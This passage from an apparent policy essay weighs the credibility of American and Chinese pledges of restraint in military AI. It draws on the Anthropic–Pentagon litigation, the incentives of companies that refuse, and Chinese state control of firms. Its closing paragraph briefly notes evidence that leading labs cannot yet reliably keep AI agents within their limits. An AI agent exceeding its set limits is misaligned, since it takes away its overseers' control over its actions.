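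The dispute is some evidence for this. Anthropic told the American military that it could not use the company's product in certain ways, and a federal judge ruled that the government had punished the company illegally. This happened in public and at great expense to Anthropic, so a Chinese analyst could hardly dismiss it as staged. The appeals court's decision may not stand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects the full court to rehear this one. Some of Anthropic's supporters deny that its independence weakens the country. According to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the court that the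 company's position strengthens the government's edge in AI.

But one company's refusal does little to stop a government that has several suppliers. If four companies can each build the system the government wants, and each would independently refuse with probability 0.8, the chance that all four refuse is only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The real figure might be higher if employees at different companies encouraged one another to hold out, or lower if the government punished the first company to refuse. Anthropic argues that the September ruling poses this danger because it leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

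A rival that feared an American attack would also have to count on courts that are slow and least willing to interfere in wartime. By late November the case had run for more than eight months without a final ruling, whereas an AI attack might take hours. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The court, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

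Anthropic's two restrictions protected American citizens from surveillance and kept a human in control of lethal weapons. Neither concerned the promise of restraint that China would want, and an attack on China with a human in control would not have violated the second. A company might refuse to help conquer another country, but so far none has had to decide.

Independent companies and courts make an American pledge somewhat more credible, mainly because they would make a breach slower and more visible. They would matter more against a president who spent months preparing to dominate a rival than against one who decided overnight. They would add more credibility if the laws on contractors protected companies that stated their limits openly, as Henderson thinks they already do, but the government would then have less reliable suppliers.

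### China's hold on its companies

China's government can direct its companies much more easily. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies must submit chatbots for a security assessment before offering them to the public, and most large firms have a Communist Party committee. When new rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their customised agents. Either company seems very unlikely to sue the army over limits on the use of its models, or to win if it did.

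If Xi promised that no Chinese company would do a particular thing with AI, he would have a better chance than an American president of making the companies comply. But if he or a successor changed his mind, no company or judge could delay him, whereas American companies and courts could delay a president. A rival that fears domination should worry more about a leader breaking the promise than about a company ignoring it.

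The Chinese government's control also has gaps. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and neither the developers nor the Party can recall the copies. The Party can also order a laboratory to keep its AI agents within their limits, but the order works only as well as the engineers can carry it out. Evidence from 2026 suggests that even the leading American laboratories cannot yet do this reliably.
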